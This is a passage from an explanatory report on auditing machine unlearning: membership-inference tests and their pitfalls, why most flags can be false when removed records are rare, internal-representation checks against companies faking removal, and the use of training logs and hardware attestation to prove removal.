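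The comparison group caused at least part of the error. The supposedly unseen passages came from different books than the forget set, so the test also picked up differences between the books. For the Qwen model, the researchers replaced them with passages from the same pool as the forget set that they had not used for fine-tuning. The AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523, with the model unchanged. They did this after seeing the first results, and only for that model. A check before fine-tuning would have missed the problem, because the two groups then looked much alike, with an AUC of about 0.46.

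With a valid comparison for ArxivMIA and Llama, they audited three approximate methods: gradient ascent combined with training on the retained records, negative preference optimization with the same addition, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to agree with the original only on the retained records. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions in the same run:

- Its AUC had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
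- Its loss on the forget set had to rise by at least half as much as retraining raised it, while its average loss on the retained records moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity on retained and on new text could rise by no more than 10 percent.

The retrained model passed in all three runs, but no tested configuration of the approximate methods did. Several versions of gradient ascent would have passed a test based on AUC alone, but they reached an average AUC near 0.5 only by severely damaging the model. Their perplexity on the retained records rose by a factor of at least 12, and in the worst case by a factor of 49 million.

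Routine model updates can also confuse an audit. Further fine-tuning on 200 new records, without deleting anything, changed the loss on the forget set by 13 percent as much as retraining did. An auditor should examine the model before the company updates it again, or account for the update's effect.

The audit is a good template for checking that the 40 chats were removed, because a company can repeat fine-tuning without them. The company needs a few retrained models to validate the test, not a new one for every request. The audit can't check the newsletter item, which entered during pretraining, because the company would have to repeat pretraining without it to get a control model. Gulati and Wunder also limit their conclusions to small models fine-tuned through added components, so larger models may behave differently.

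### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of 10,100 chats a company has actually removed from a model, and the true number is 100. The regulator's test correctly flags 60 percent of the removed chats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 10,000. That gives 60 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so only about 11 percent of the flags are right.

If π is the share of removed records, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags, called precision, is

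precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

To make half the flags correct in this example, the regulator would have to reduce the false-positive rate from 5 to 0.6 percent without missing more of the removed chats.

Even much better tests can produce many false flags when the records they look for are rare. Gulati and Wunder also tried to identify removed records by comparing each record's loss before and after retraining. This method and a similar one reached AUCs above 0.99, but they still project that only 37 to 79 percent of flags would be correct with one removed record per 100 others. For tests of whether a document was used in training, Banaei and colleagues calculate that, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, more than 99 in 100 flags would be wrong if 0.2 percent of the candidate documents were in the training data.

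Other evidence makes the problem less severe. In the regulator's example, a flag multiplies the odds by 60/5, or 12. Odds of 1 to 100 become 12 to 100, which gives the 11 percent probability above. If account records already showed a 50 percent probability that the company had removed a particular chat, a flag would raise it to 92 percent. A membership test is more useful for confirming a well-founded claim than for searching a large archive.

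### Looking inside the model

Every test so far depends on the model's output, which the company controls. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a dishonest company could exploit this. They produced submissions that gave the answers a verifier expects after removal, although the internal processing that held the information had not changed. Three output-based checks accepted about 97 percent of these submissions.

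The researchers then built a check that compares the internal representations of the original and changed models to detect changes that affect the removed data more than similar data the company was allowed to keep. The check rejected more than 99 percent of the deceptive submissions. It accepted 98.9 percent of genuine removals of a whole category or person, and 94.9 percent of genuine removals of individual images.

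All the tested models were image classifiers, so the results don't show that the check would work on a language model. Zhou and colleagues also counted a removal as genuine if the company had carried out any recognized unlearning method, including approximate ones. One of these was SCRUB, which failed the audit by Gulati and Wunder in a different setting. So the check can show that a company acted specifically on the data it was asked to remove, but not that nothing of that data remains. When the company processed only three quarters of a request to remove individual images, the check still accepted the result 65 percent of the time.

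### Why proof has to concern the procedure

Even someone with complete access to a model's weights can't always tell which data produced them. For example, if a model has only one weight, and training sets it to the average of the numbers in the data, then the datasets {2, 4} and {3, 3} both give a weight of 3, so nobody can tell from the weight whether 2 was in the data. Language models are far more complicated, but each training step still adds up the contributions of many texts, and different texts can add up to the same step. Gulati and Wunder cite Thudi and colleagues (2022) for the point that a model's behavior alone cannot establish the history of its data.

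By definition, an exact unlearning procedure must produce every possible model as often as retraining without the removed data would. No one can check this by examining a single finished model, so a company that wants to prove exact removal must prove which records it trained on, which checkpoint it started from, and which program it ran.

Testing the finished model is more useful for some requests than for others. If the legal question is only whether someone can extract the child's street, thorough attacks on the model are relevant evidence, however it was trained. But an opt-out concerns what data the company uses. The parent asked the company not to use the chats, and no test of the finished model can fully confirm that it complied.

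### What users, auditors and regulators can see

The evidence available depends on how much access the company gives or a regulator demands.

| Who is checking | What they can examine | Was the data used? | Was it removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent with a chatbot account | Answers | Reciting a long, distinctive text is strong evidence of use; silence proves nothing | A leaked detail is a warning sign; silence may come from a filter |
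| An outsider with token probabilities | Losses and rankings | Planted markers can show it; tests on other text are weak | Can find hidden traces but rarely has a valid comparison |
| An auditor with the models from before and after removal | The change in loss on each record | The company can supply a comparison model | Can run an audit like Gulati and Wunder's on fine-tuning data |
| An auditor who can also see inside both models | Weights, gradients and internal representations | Adds little without training records | Can look for information that outputs hide |
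| A regulator with training records | Datasets, logs and checkpoints | Can search the data | Can repeat part of the training |

Gulati and Wunder note that a regulator, unlike an ordinary user, may hold the models from both before and after removal. Whether it does depends on its powers and on whether the company kept the earlier model. Keeping that model has a drawback for the people who requested removal, because it still contains the data the company promised to remove. Comparing the two models can also reveal which records people asked to delete, so the company would have to restrict who can see both.

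More access doesn't help if the auditor runs too few tests. Shankar and colleagues conclude that current unlearning benchmarks measure suppression well but are not enough to certify removal. Xu and colleagues propose a procedure in which a failed inspection rules out a pass and a missing inspection leaves the company's claim unsupported. An outside processor's confirmation that it deleted its copy also doesn't count as verified removal.

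### What training logs and attestations would add

A training log like the one used for replay could also let others check a promise about the procedure. The company would publish a hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. The regulator could then restore a checkpoint, repeat a stretch of training from the log and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the company had trained on the child's chats but left them out of the log, the two should differ.

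The regulator could repeat only part of the training run. Suppose the log divides the run into 1,000 stretches and the regulator repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If the company had hidden the 40 chats in 40 different stretches, the regulator would have about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one of those stretches, but only a 5 percent chance if all the chats were in a single stretch.

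This works best if repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, as it did in Abdullah X's tests on a single processor. For a model trained on thousands of processors, the regulator would have to tolerate small rounding differences, and the effect of 40 chats might be too small to distinguish from them.

Attestation is another way to support a claim about the procedure. Special hardware can produce a signed statement that a particular program ran on particular data. This could spare the regulator some of the repeated training and confirm that the model the auditor examined is the one customers use. For their check, Zhou and colleagues assume that the auditor is examining the right model through an honest system. They also mention cryptographic proofs of unlearning among earlier approaches, but note that such methods tie the company to particular training procedures, retained records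 or infrastructure.

A log or an attestation has to exist from the start of training, so neither can be added after training ends. Both also cover only the records that someone thought to look for.
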